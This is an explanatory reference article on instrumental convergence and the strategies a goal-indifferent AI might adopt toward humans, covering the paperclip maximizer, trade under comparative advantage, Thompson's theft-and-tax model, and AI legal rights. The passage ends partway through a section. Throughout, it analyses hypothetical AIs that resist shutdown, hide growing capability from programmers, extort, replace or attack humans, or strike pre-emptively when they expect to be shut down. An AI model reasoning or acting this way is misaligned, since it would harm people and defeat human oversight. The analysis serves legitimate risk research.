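# Non-convergent instrumental strategies: which AI behaviours depend on the AI's particular goals

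## What makes a strategy convergent, and how to test the claim

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different goals would adopt many of the same means. For example, neither an AI that designs bridges nor an AI that plays chess can work without electricity or after someone has switched it off, so each has a reason to secure a power supply and stay running. Much of the case for catastrophic risk from AI depends on this hypothesis, because it lets people make predictions about a system whose goal they don't know.

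Non-convergent strategies suit only AIs with particular goals or in particular circumstances. Many of the examples are comforting. An AI might trade with humans, preserve them for what they know, or leave them alone because it already has plenty. If such strategies were convergent, humans could expect tolerable treatment from almost any advanced AI. Otherwise, their treatment depends on what the AI wants or on how long the circumstances last.

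### Goals, means and utility functions

A final goal, also called a terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental strategy is a course of action an agent takes because it serves a final goal. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare agents to drivers who are headed to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

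The literature usually represents a final goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained the need for one with the example of a robot that should play both chess and checkers. Before each action the robot has to weigh one game against the other, and it can use the numbers to do this. Because an agent can seldom be sure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the products to get the action's expected utility, and takes the action with the highest total. "Wanting" here means only ranking outcomes and choosing actions in line with the ranking.

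*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) began the modern discussion of convergent strategies. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, called drives, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. According to the paper, such systems will model and improve themselves. They will clarify their goals, write them down as utility functions and come close to economically rational behaviour. They will protect their utility functions from changes and their measures of success from corruption. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently.

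The version in the 2008 conference proceedings, Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot that has no hostile purpose. Without special precautions, it resists being turned off, tries to break into other machines and copy itself, and seeks resources regardless of the danger to others. In the talk, Omohundro argued that a robot plays no more chess once it is turned off, and that more space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal.

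In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its name and standard wording. He argues that certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success under a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He names five such aims: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. Self-preservation helps because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal, and goal-content integrity helps because an agent that still has the goal will keep trying to achieve it.

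Bostrom included exceptions with his list. An agent might rewrite its own goal so that trading partners can trust its promises. One with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. One that has no easy way to expand, or that arrives after rivals have taken everything in reach, may gain nothing by going after more resources. So the thesis was always limited to a "wide range" of cases, which leaves open how many goals are enough and whether a strategy has to be the best one for those goals or merely a useful one. Most of the disputes over non-convergent strategies depend on the second question.

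### A definition one can apply

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* closes the gap. (Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend; Yudkowsky wrote much of it.) Take all the policies open to an agent, where a policy is a whole plan of action, and use some simple property to divide them into those that have it, X, and those that lack it, not-X. Then find the best policy for each of many goals. If for most goals that one can describe compactly the best policy lies in X, then X is a convergent instrumental strategy. With π for a policy and U<sub>k</sub> for the utility function of goal number k, the condition is

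$$\underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[\,U_k \mid \pi\,] \in X \quad \text{for most } k,$$

where the left-hand side stands for the policy with the highest expected utility.

Arbital gives the example of four superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human. One makes paperclips, one makes diamonds, one keeps a single button pressed for as long as possible, and one builds a flourishing civilisation of happy beings. Their plans would differ a great deal in detail. For example, diamonds don't need to contain iron. But all four would have to move matter and energy, and none would gain by doing it wastefully, so "transport matter and energy efficiently" qualifies as X.

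Arbital proposes defining "most" by taking all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple language, discarding those that could not work as utility functions, and requiring that at least 90% of the rest have their best policy in X. The entry calls the 90% threshold arbitrary. Nobody could carry out this count, because it would mean finding the best real-world plan for each of an astronomical number of goals. People therefore have to judge whether 90% looks right, but the definition does specify that they are judging where the best policy lies.

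The paperclip maker among the four has become the field's stock example. A paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it stands in for any AI that is indifferent to humans. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) credits the example to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an agent that always prefers, among the actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips. According to GreaterWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such an AI and because paperclips carry little emotional weight.

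A developer could build a paperclip maximizer by accident. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* describes an organisation that wants a sensible, limited AI but makes an obscure mistake. The AI's utility function becomes tied to the patch of computer memory that records how well it is doing, so the AI sets about filling the universe with copies of that memory pattern, which happens to resemble a microscopic paperclip. A diamond maximizer would have nearly the same intermediate goals. If a strategy is useful to the paperclip maximizer for reasons that don't depend on paperclips, it will probably be useful to many other agents too.

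### Why it is not enough for a strategy to help

People often argue that a strategy is convergent because it would be useful for almost any goal, but this is not enough if there is a rival policy, an alternative that achieves more of the same goal. Arbital gives the example of plane tickets. Buying a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco gets a traveller there, which is better than staying at home. But if another seller charges $400 for the same journey, a traveller with any other use for $19,600 will buy the cheaper ticket, which is the rival policy here.

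A table with invented numbers shows how much "helps with every goal" can differ from "best for most goals". Each score measures how much of the goal a policy achieves, where 0 is the result of doing nothing and 100 is the best possible result.

| Policy | Make paperclips | Make diamonds | Keep a button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire local workshops | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Build automated factories | 90 | 65 | 5 |
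| Build a fortified bunker | 5 | 5 | 95 |

Hiring workshops helps with every goal and has the highest average, 55 against about 53 for the factories and 35 for the bunker. An adviser recommending one policy without knowing the client's goal might well choose it. But none of these three clients would take the advice, because each cares only about its own goal. The makers of paperclips and diamonds do better with factories, and the button-presser does better with the bunker.

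General strategies also pass the test more easily than specific ones, because they include more policies. "Build automated factories" is best for two of the three goals, while "build installations of your own", which covers both the factories and the bunker, includes the best policy for all three. Arbital observes that it is hard to imagine how an agent could usually do better by never acquiring any resources, but that "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is very likely worse than some other strategy.

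Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* applies the rival-policy test to reassuring predictions about AI. It argues that for a friendly policy that yields some paperclips, there will generally be an unfriendly one that yields more, and that an agent simply looking for paperclips will keep searching until it finds the unfriendly one. It also warns that people's motives can bias such predictions. An employee who wants a raise can easily believe that it would be good for the company, and on hearing that the money might be spent on computers instead, will start finding reasons to think computers are overrated. People who want an AI to keep them alive have a similar motive to dismiss the alternatives.

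Suppose, as Arbital does, that a paperclip maximizer with nobody to oppose it could make 10<sup>55</sup> paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it reached. The test then implies that the agent should expect at least that many paperclips from whatever policy it chooses. Anyone who predicts a gentler policy has to explain how it would yield more than 10<sup>55</sup>, not just more than zero.

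A better rival makes convergence on X improbable, but it doesn't show that the rival itself is convergent, and Arbital acknowledges that somebody may later find a version of X that beats the rival. The argument also depends on the AI having "nobody to oppose it". An AI that humans can still switch off either lacks the 10<sup>55</sup> option or has it only at great risk, so its ranking of policies may be quite different.

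### The rejected candidates

Most of Arbital's list consists of strategies that its author considers probably convergent. They include gathering matter and energy and defending them, preventing competitors from coming into existence, sending self-copying probes to other galaxies, modelling the world accurately, avoiding shutdown, and keeping programmers from noticing that the AI is growing more capable. At the end come seven entries under the heading "Non-plausibly-convergent strategies". In paraphrase, they are:

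1. Keep the local living things alive in order to trade with them.
2. Explore many kinds of conscious existence and experience, of a sort that humans would recognise as diverse, in order to satisfy curiosity.
3. Bring about other intelligences that do not want paperclips, for example by leaving the code for self-copying unencrypted and letting random mutations in, on the ground that accurate copying is too hard.
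4. Come to see that other activities are more rewarding than paperclips.
5. Keep humans for the knowledge in their DNA and their cultural experience.
6. Keep humans because they might one day contribute something valuable to the science of paperclips.
7. Keep humans because the AI already has enough resources for everything else it wants.

Arbital does not argue separately for each rejection on the list. It applies the general rule that a strategy is not convergent if another one gets more paperclips, and the companion entry describes rival strategies only for trade and for the value of human experience. Readers who doubt the other rejections have to reconstruct the reasoning themselves.

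The seven also differ in kind. Trade, stored human knowledge and future human discoveries are possible means to paperclips, so they can lose to a policy that produces more paperclips. Curiosity about experience and the discovery that something else is more rewarding both describe an agent that wants, or comes to want, something besides paperclips. Mutating copies would be an accident that the AI failed to prevent. The argument from plentiful resources is only that the AI would lose nothing that matters by keeping humans, not that it would benefit from them.

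### Doing something as a means and valuing it for itself

Two agents can behave identically even though one wants something as a means and the other wants it as an end. Arbital again uses the example of plane tickets. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Likewise, an agent can gather resources without valuing them for their own sake. A paperclip maximizer that did value them that way would make fewer paperclips, because it would have a reason to hoard its metal. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" on similar grounds. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

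Humans do have some separate drives of this kind. Natural selection made them curious even about useless facts, whereas a pure paperclip maximizer would care only about the value of information, meaning the expected gain from learning something before making a choice.

The difference shows when circumstances change, because an agent keeps using a means only while it serves the agent's goal. A chess program protects its pawns most of the time, but sacrifices one as soon as doing so improves its chance of checkmate. Someone who had watched it for a while without seeing a sacrifice might think it was protective of pawns. Bostrom makes the same point about cooperation. An AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi might promote human welfare as long as that was the best way to get digits, but its behaviour would change abruptly if it expected to get more by destroying humanity. If that situation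 had never arisen, years of good behaviour would not distinguish this AI from one that cared about people.

An agent that values a thing for itself may not follow a convergent strategy that would use it up. Arbital points out that if a particular oak tree is precious to you, you will not cut it down for timber, even though most other goals you might have had would recommend cutting it.

The boundary is less clear in systems that learn by reward. Such a system may repeat whatever came before past successes without reasoning about consequences. According to Arbital, some ways of developing AI could also produce agents that value a former means for its own sake, as evolution did with human curiosity. An AI could acquire behaviours this way even if they fail the convergence test.

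### Three kinds of strategy

Convergent or not convergent is too coarse a choice for the candidates above. A strategy that nearly every AI would follow until it outgrew its need for human labour is different from one that only an unusually sentimental AI would ever follow, and both would land under "not convergent". A three-way sorting keeps them apart:

- A convergent strategy is the best available for most final goals in the circumstances most likely to hold.
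- A condition-dependent strategy is best for most final goals, but only while a stated circumstance lasts.
- A goal-dependent strategy is best only for agents with particular final goals.

The sorting, and the labels "condition-dependent" and "goal-dependent", are this reference's own and not standard terms.

In the invented table, "Build installations of your own" was best for all three goals, which makes it convergent in that tiny world. The bunker is goal-dependent, because only the button-presser would choose it. If the agent does not yet have the tools to build factories or a bunker, hiring workshops is the best policy for every goal until it gets them. Hiring is therefore condition-dependent in a world where agents start without tools and later get them, and we should ask how long agents will go without tools.

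Every behaviour is best for some goal, since an agent could value the behaviour for its own sake. Calling a behaviour goal-dependent is therefore a weak claim, and it does not mean the behaviour is unlikely. If developers learned to build AIs that reliably cared about people, sparing people would be common, even though it would depend on the AIs' goals.

### Limits of the test

A finding of convergence describes the default for most possible goals. According to Arbital, designers might deliberately build an exception, such as an AI with a small, bounded task and a penalty for side effects, which would take only the resources it needed. Whether any laboratory will build one is a separate question. The definition also leaves open whether an agent will pursue a strategy that would serve its goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) remarks that money would serve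 many of his goals but that he still would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things too.

The test also assumes that the optimiser can find the best policy, or at least a better one than humans can see. A weaker system may settle for a policy that merely helps, or miss a strategy altogether. For example, it will not seek more computing power as a means unless it understands that it is a program and works better on more hardware. Arbital concedes that an AI is much more likely to lack this kind of efficiency early in its growth. This matters for the friendly candidates, because that is also when an AI would depend most on humans. In 2016 Arbital judged that machine-learning systems were still below the level at which convergent reasoning should appear. Researchers have since begun to look for it in real language models; *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), for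 example, does so using training checkpoints of OLMo-3.

The most awkward limit of this test is that the result depends on how one counts goals. If the table had five columns for five slightly different buttons, the bunker would be best for five goals out of seven. Arbital's count of short programs avoids hand-picking goals but requires other choices. Its limit of 1,000 bits is 125 bytes, about the length of one sentence, and it is hard to see how a program that short could specify the flourishing civilisation in the entry's own example. Half of all bit strings of up to 1,000 bits are exactly 1,000 bits long, so a simple count, before any filtering, would consist mostly of programs at or near the maximum length. Giving shorter programs more weight would favour a different set of goals.

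Tarsney uses another way of counting, which treats an agent's goal as a random draw in which any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes. This expresses ignorance about the goal, but it makes the result sensitive to how the outcomes are divided. Thorstad argues that in one formal model of this type, replacing a single shutdown state with many near-identical harmless ones reverses which option most goals favour. To predict what a real AI will do, we would want to weight goals by how likely developers are to produce them, on purpose or by accident, and neither method does this.

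## Trading with humans

Trade comes first on Arbital's list of rejected strategies, and it probably has more theory behind it than the other six combined. The hope is that an AI with no concern for people would still leave them alive, with their property, because it would gain from trading with them. Economists have known since David Ricardo's work in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is worse at everything, so the AI's superior ability doesn't by itself rule out such gains.

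### Comparative advantage

Ricardo's result depends on opportunity cost, which is what a producer gives up by doing one job instead of another. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates this with Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. In economists' terms, Betty has a comparative advantage at tax returns because she gives up less by doing them.

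The same reasoning can apply to an AI and a human. Suppose the AI owns one machine. The machine and the human can each spend a day making either wire, which the AI wants for its paperclips, or medicine, which the human wants. The numbers are invented.

| | Wire per day | Or medicine per day | Medicine given up per unit of wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's machine | 50 units | 100 doses | 2 doses |
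| The human | 3 units | 1 dose | 1/3 of a dose |

The AI is far better at both jobs. But it gives up two doses of medicine for each unit of wire it makes, while the human gives up only a third of a dose, so both gain from trading at any rate in between. Suppose they trade one dose per unit. The human spends the day making wire, trades 3 units to the AI and ends the day with 3 doses instead of 1. The AI spends 3% of the day making those 3 doses, which reduces its own wire output by 1.5 units, and receives 3 units in return. It ends the day with 51.5 units instead of 50.

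The AI gains from this deal however large its lead is. If it became ten times faster at both jobs, it would still gain 1.5 units a day, though that would be a much smaller share of its output.

### What the theorem leaves out

Ricardo compared trading with not trading. He assumed that both parties exist and that each keeps its own resources. This was reasonable for England and Portugal, since neither could dismantle the other and put its land to better use. A sufficiently powerful AI might be able to do the equivalent to humans.

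The human in the example has to eat, keep warm and live somewhere. Suppose the energy, land and metal this takes would run a second machine like the first, which makes 50 units of wire a day. The AI's choices then look like this:

| What the AI does | Wire per day |
|---|---|
| Ignores the human | 50 |
| Trades with the human | 51.5 |
| Takes all the human's wire and pays nothing | 53 |
| Uses the human's resources to run a second machine | 100 |

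As Ricardo's theorem implies, the AI gets more from trading with the human than from ignoring them, but it gets far more from replacing them. Lowering the price of the human's labour wouldn't change this, because even free labour only gets the AI to 53. Arbital gives the same reply to the Ricardo argument without the numbers: trading with humans would yield some paperclips, but taking the humans apart and using their atoms for purpose-built paperclip producers would yield more.

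Replacement also uses resources, since the AI has to build the machine and overcome any human resistance. But a one-time loss has to be very large to matter for long. In the example, replacement is worth 48.5 units a day more than trade, so it would make up a loss of 4,850 units in 100 days.

It matters more whether the human uses up anything the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein discuss an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Steering robots around a server room would take computing time it could spend finding primes, so it might pay humans to look after the servers. If the AI is short of energy, this arrangement fails, because humans need energy too, and the AI does better by taking over the world's power supply and letting them starve. If it is short of specialised computer chips, which humans don't need to survive, hiring them makes sense. In the wire example, a shortage of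 chips would mean that the AI couldn't run a second machine. Seizing the human's resources would then leave it at 50 units, less than it would get by trading. Taking the wire without paying would still bring in more than trading, 53 units, for as long as the human kept producing it.

Chip factories need energy, land and metal, so an AI short only of chips could turn much of what humans use into chips over a decade, even if it couldn't do so over a day. Salib and Goldstein suggest that this conflict might ease as the AI becomes more powerful, since an AI short of energy could develop fusion reactors and then have enough. This seems right for an AI with a modest goal, but one that wants to find as many primes or make as many paperclips as possible would use the new energy too. Even with abundant energy, a robot designed to maintain servers would still do the job better than a person.

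They also point out that humans might remain better than machines at some physical tasks for longer than people expect. An AI trained on human writing might even prefer that humans do certain jobs. That preference would make trade more likely, but trade on this basis would depend on the AI's particular goals. What humans know or might discover is a different kind of asset, since an AI may be able to copy it or discover it independently.

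### Ants and bees

People who expect AIs not to trade with humans often point out that we don't trade with ants. In a post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, Katja Grace (2023) argued that they draw the wrong lesson from this. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing we want, and that we could take it if they did. Grace thinks both claims are mostly false. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, keep other insects off crops, or carry glue to a crack in a wall. We can kill ants and take their crumbs, but we can't force them to do this work.

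She estimates what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar, so she supposes $5 would tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass at roughly 70 g a day, which she guesses is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. By these estimates, the colony could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while human cleaners cost around $35 an hour.

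In her view, what prevents this trade is the lack of a shared language. People have no way to describe a job to ants or offer them payment for it, and ants may be unable to understand a promise or remember one for five minutes. AIs and humans can talk to each other, so the comparison with ants doesn't show that AIs wouldn't trade with humans.

Grace makes a good case about ants, but her argument removes only one of the obstacles to trade. The ants would also have to work reliably, keep their side of the bargain, and be cheaper than any technology that could do the same job. Nobody would keep paying a colony $5 a day to collect crumbs if a robot could do it for $1. Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, whereas ants can do many things that humans can't, so humans would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. She replies that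 this point need not arrive at the same time as AI becomes very powerful.

She also notes that even a creature with no skills can offer to move out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it. Humans could make an AI the same offer, but the AI would get the land, and people could repeat the offer only while they had somewhere else to go. The AI might also find it easier to threaten people than to compensate them. And the deal would be worth less to the AI because some of the billions of people involved would refuse to leave or would sabotage whatever it built.

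Bees are a better comparison than ants because humans value what bees produce. Their usefulness has kept them alive, but it has given them no say in the terms on which they exchange honey for shelter. Beekeepers choose which bees breed, move the hives where they please, calm the bees with smoke, replace the honey they take with sugar syrup, and kill queens that don't perform. Humans have also changed the animals they work with to suit themselves, as when they turned wolves into dogs, and an AI might prefer altered humans to the present kind.

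### Thompson's model

An AI that exploited humans the way beekeepers exploit bees would have a reason to keep them alive and productive. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) models this incentive with an AI that gives human welfare no weight. The AI wants paperclips, which require zinc, and it can either buy or steal zinc from the humans who produce and own it. Thompson considers four situations, each worse for humans than the one before.

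| Situation | The AI's payoffs, from best to worst | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish theft | Steal unpunished > trade > steal and suffer the penalty | Trades, if the threat of punishment is credible |
| Humans can flee to a rival AI | Steal everything > skim > steal after people have fled > trade | Skims, if patient |
| One AI rules everybody | Steal everything > tax > steal from people who now produce less > trade | Taxes, if patient |
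| The AI gets only one chance to take anything | Steal a full stock > trade > ignore humans > steal from people who produce only for themselves | Pays in advance, if patient enough to wait for delivery |

In the first situation the AI moves first, and if it steals, humans decide whether to punish it, for example by fining it, capping its electricity or computing power, or cutting off its internet access. Punishing the AI has downsides for humans too, so they will do it only if tolerating the theft would be worse for them. The AI can work this out beforehand. If the threat is credible, the AI trades, because trading is better for it than stealing and being punished.

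In the second situation, the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs of equal strength are nearby. If the local AI takes everything, people permanently move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. So the AI has to choose between taking a large amount once, with little left to take afterwards, and taking a moderate amount indefinitely.

Call the one-off haul *S*, the moderate amount *T*, and the poor pickings after people have gone *s*. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, expresses the AI's patience: it is the weight the AI gives to the next period compared with the present one. Skimming for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), while stealing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

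$$\delta\,(S - s) \;\ge\; S - T.$$

The right-hand side is what the AI gains today by taking everything, and the left-hand side is the discounted value of what it loses later. If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI skims as long as it weights the next period at least half as much as this one.

In the third situation, the AI has no rivals, or its rivals collude with it, so people have nowhere to go. The same inequality applies, because people who have lost everything produce less afterwards. Thompson borrows this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a dictator who expects to stay in power has an interest in the country's output and so leaves people enough to keep working. An AI in this position might even commit itself to a fixed tax schedule so that people would produce more. Thompson extends the argument to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare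 and education whenever doing so raised output.

In the fourth situation, the AI has no long-term stake. It will steal any stock of zinc it finds, so humans produce only what they need for themselves, which is too little to be worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. It will do this if the discounted value of the later delivery at least equals its payoff from ignoring humans. Humans deliver as promised because otherwise the AI would take what they had. Thompson adapted this case from a study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

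He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans cannot credibly punish the AI, they have no way to leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He thinks short-sightedness is unlikely, because a digital AI can be backed up and has most of its existence ahead of it. He also warns that some safety proposals could backfire by making AIs care only about the near future.

The AI never trades in either of the middle situations. Once nobody can punish it, paying for zinc is its worst option in every period, and it spares people because it wants to rob them again. This is much better for people than extinction, but far from the partnership that "trade" suggests.

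### Adding replacement to the model

In all four of Thompson's situations, only humans produce zinc, and the AI can't replace them. Thompson defends this in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better at making zinc, it would leave the work to humans because its processing power would be worth more on problems such as interstellar engineering. But a zinc plant with its own simple controls would need little of that processing power, and it might run on the resources that humans were using.

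It is easy to add the missing option. Suppose the AI can pay a one-off cost *K* to remove people and install machines, and then receives *R* in every period instead of the tax *T*. Replacement is worth *R*/(1 − δ) − *K*, so it beats taxation when

$$R - T \;>\; (1 - \delta)\,K.$$

As the AI becomes more patient, δ approaches 1 and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. In the wire example, *R* is 50 and *T* is at most 3. Even if replacing people uses up 1,000 units of wire, the AI will do it if it gives tomorrow more than about 95.3% of the weight it gives today. So patience, which protects people in Thompson's version, makes the AI more likely to replace them here. A short-sighted AI might accept low human output because the machines would take too long to make up for the wire used in the replacement.

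The other protections weaken too. Rival AIs have no reason to take in refugees if they can build machines that produce more, and people gain nothing by refusing to make zinc that a machine can make instead. Thompson's three conditions therefore don't fit an AI that can replace people. Such an AI is dangerous when humans can't punish it, it can replace their work cheaply, and it has a use for the resources they live on.

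Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI in his conclusion. He argues that it would have little reason to steal, and that if it harmed people as a side effect, for instance by polluting, they might pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they would pay with. If the AI wants nothing that humans have, they have nothing to offer, and if it does want something, we still need a reason why it wouldn't take it.

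His model still seems useful for a narrower case, in which an AI has escaped human control but can't yet do without human labour. Most AIs in that position would have reason to keep people working, whatever their final goals.

### Respect for property and law

Thompson generalises from his first situation, arguing that even a misaligned AI will follow the law because credible punishment makes trade the cheapest way to get resources. One could go further and propose respect for property as a convergent strategy. Almost any project is easier when others keep their contracts and nobody has to guard every warehouse, so an AI would want the system of property to survive and would not want to damage it.

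The rival policy is to follow the law only when breaking it wouldn't leave the AI better off. In Thompson's own model, humans let a theft pass if punishing it would cost more than the loss, and the AI then steals. It could take a great deal through many small thefts. The model also assumes that humans always notice theft. Suppose instead that the AI is punished with probability *p*, and that an unpunished theft is worth 10 to it, a punished one −20 and an honest purchase 6. Stealing is then worth 10 − 30*p* on average, so the AI stays honest only while *p* is above about 13%. An AI that could disable the courts or the monitoring would also have to compare honest dealing with doing so.

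This kind of obedience depends on effective enforcement. Salib and Goldstein mention a different approach, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, of training AIs to want to comply with the law. If the training worked, the AI would respect property even when nobody could force it to, but only because it wanted to comply with the law.

### Legal rights for AIs

Punishment only deters an agent that has something to lose. Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that a misaligned AI in this position already expects to be shut down, so threatening it with further penalties does little. They propose giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrongfully harm them. Companies already have these rights, even though they don't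 share all our goals.

They consider AIs of moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but which could still lose a fight. Without rights, the two sides face these payoffs, with the AIs' payoff first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked.

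Whether a right not to be deleted is enough depends on the payoffs. It is enough if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 and the law makes humans give 1,500 of that to AIs that submit. The AIs then do better by submitting than by rebelling, and humans still do better by exploiting them than by leaving them alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999, no such transfer works. Humans would have to hand over at least 1,000 to make submission as good for the AIs as fighting, which would leave humans with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they get from peace without exploitation. AIs might also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that required them to give up so much.

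Contracts can benefit both humans and AIs. A single treaty not to attack would be worthless, because no court would survive a successful attack to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each party, and the parties can keep making bargains as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 bargains, each party has earned more than 5,000, which makes peace worth more than a successful attack.

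Salib and Goldstein cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In one review of research on trade and war, about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. This is decent evidence that trade restrains people who need one another. However, neither side in these conflicts could have replaced the other with machines that did the same work for less.

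One weakness of the model is that it leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein remark that including it would generally only increase the number of rounds needed before peace became the better choice. With a constant discount factor δ, this isn't quite true, because an endless series of payoffs of 3 is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the parties struck one bargain a day, they could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace, but with one bargain a year the limit would be 0.06%. Any chance in each round that trading will stop has the same effect as discounting.

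The model also treats the spoils of an attack as a fixed sum, while the gains from trade keep growing. But a victorious AI could run the captured power stations and factories, so its gains would grow every day too. The choice would then depend on whether a day's trade with humans is worth more than a day's use of their resources. In the wire example, these were worth 1.5 and 50 respectively. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal provides no safety once human labour is of no use to AIs.

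One objection is that rights would let AIs grow rich and use the money to become unbeatable. Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict. They admit that the delayed conflict could be worse for humans, who might have beaten the weaker AI. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have to make regular disclosures to regulators. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would harm the AIs far more than it harmed humans.

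Salib and Goldstein's answer depends heavily on the claim that conflict is otherwise almost certain. This claim follows from their definition, which counts an AI as moderately powerful only if it would do better by attacking humans than by leaving them alone. A government would have to guess whether a particular system met this definition or could still be controlled by monitoring and ordinary shutdown. Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. They argue that an AI weak enough to control would still be controllable if it had a bank account, but acknowledge that the rights might be hard to take back.

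Even a peace that both sides prefer to war could leave humans with very little. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, and they can bargain over the remaining 20%. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning and war would destroy only 2%, it could expect about 93% from fighting. It would refuse any settlement that gave it less, so humans would get 7% at most.

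### How long trade would last

Trading with humans is a condition-dependent strategy in the three-way sorting. For most final goals, it may well be the best policy while humans can seriously hinder an AI, or while they do necessary work that no available machine can do as well with the same resources. AI systems still depend on people to build and repair their power stations, chip factories and data centres. If an AI designed to make paperclips destroyed its suppliers during this period, it would soon be unable to make more. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares found a similar condition in a formal model, in which an agent trades only as long as trade yields more than force.

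The period doesn't have to last until machines surpass humans at everything. It could end once they could keep the whole chain of supply going without people, even if they did some of the jobs badly, and once the AI could survive whatever humans did in response. These two changes could come years apart. If an AI became too strong to punish while it still needed human workers, people might find themselves in something like Thompson's third situation, taxed but alive. If machines took over the work first, humans would have little to sell but could still make an attack costly, and peace would depend on deterrence. (Bargains with distant civilisations could in principle protect people for longer, since they don't depend on human labour.)

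An AI that benefits from trading with humans also has a reason to stop. Relying on humans as its only supplier is a risk for almost any goal, so it would make sense for the AI to spend some of its earnings on machines that could do their work. Salib and Goldstein suggest banning AIs from improving at valuable tasks where humans still have an advantage. Such a law would also have to restrain human companies, because they want the same machines for commercial reasons.

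Cooperation could also fail before humans became useless. Salib and Goldstein note that peace in their model requires a game with no fixed last round. If both sides knew the date on which trade would stop benefiting them, each would have reason to attack just before it, and then to attack even earlier to preempt the other. Uncertainty about the date helps prevent this. But if humans could see their work losing value each year, they might shut the AIs down while they still could, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to act sooner.

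## Keeping humans for what they know or may discover

An AI that no longer needed human labour might still want to learn from people. Arbital's list rejects two versions of this idea. One is that the AI would keep humans for the knowledge in their DNA and culture, which it might be able to copy. The other is that it would keep them for ideas about paperclips that nobody has had yet.

### What an AI could learn from humans

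Human genomes contain the results of billions of years of evolutionary trial and error. Brains hold skills and memories that nobody has written down, and cultures preserve thousands of languages, techniques and ways of organising a society. An AI can't be sure which of these will help with its goal, so almost any AI has some reason not to lose them.

One argument for keeping humans is that studying them could help an AI predict what aliens are like. An AI that spreads through space may eventually meet other civilisations, or the AIs they built, which could be the greatest threat to its plans. Humanity is the only technological civilisation it can study up close. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might therefore preserve human history and run simulations of it, to learn what kinds of minds evolution tends to produce and what kinds of AIs those minds tend to build. Some supporters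 think this research could stay useful for billions of years.

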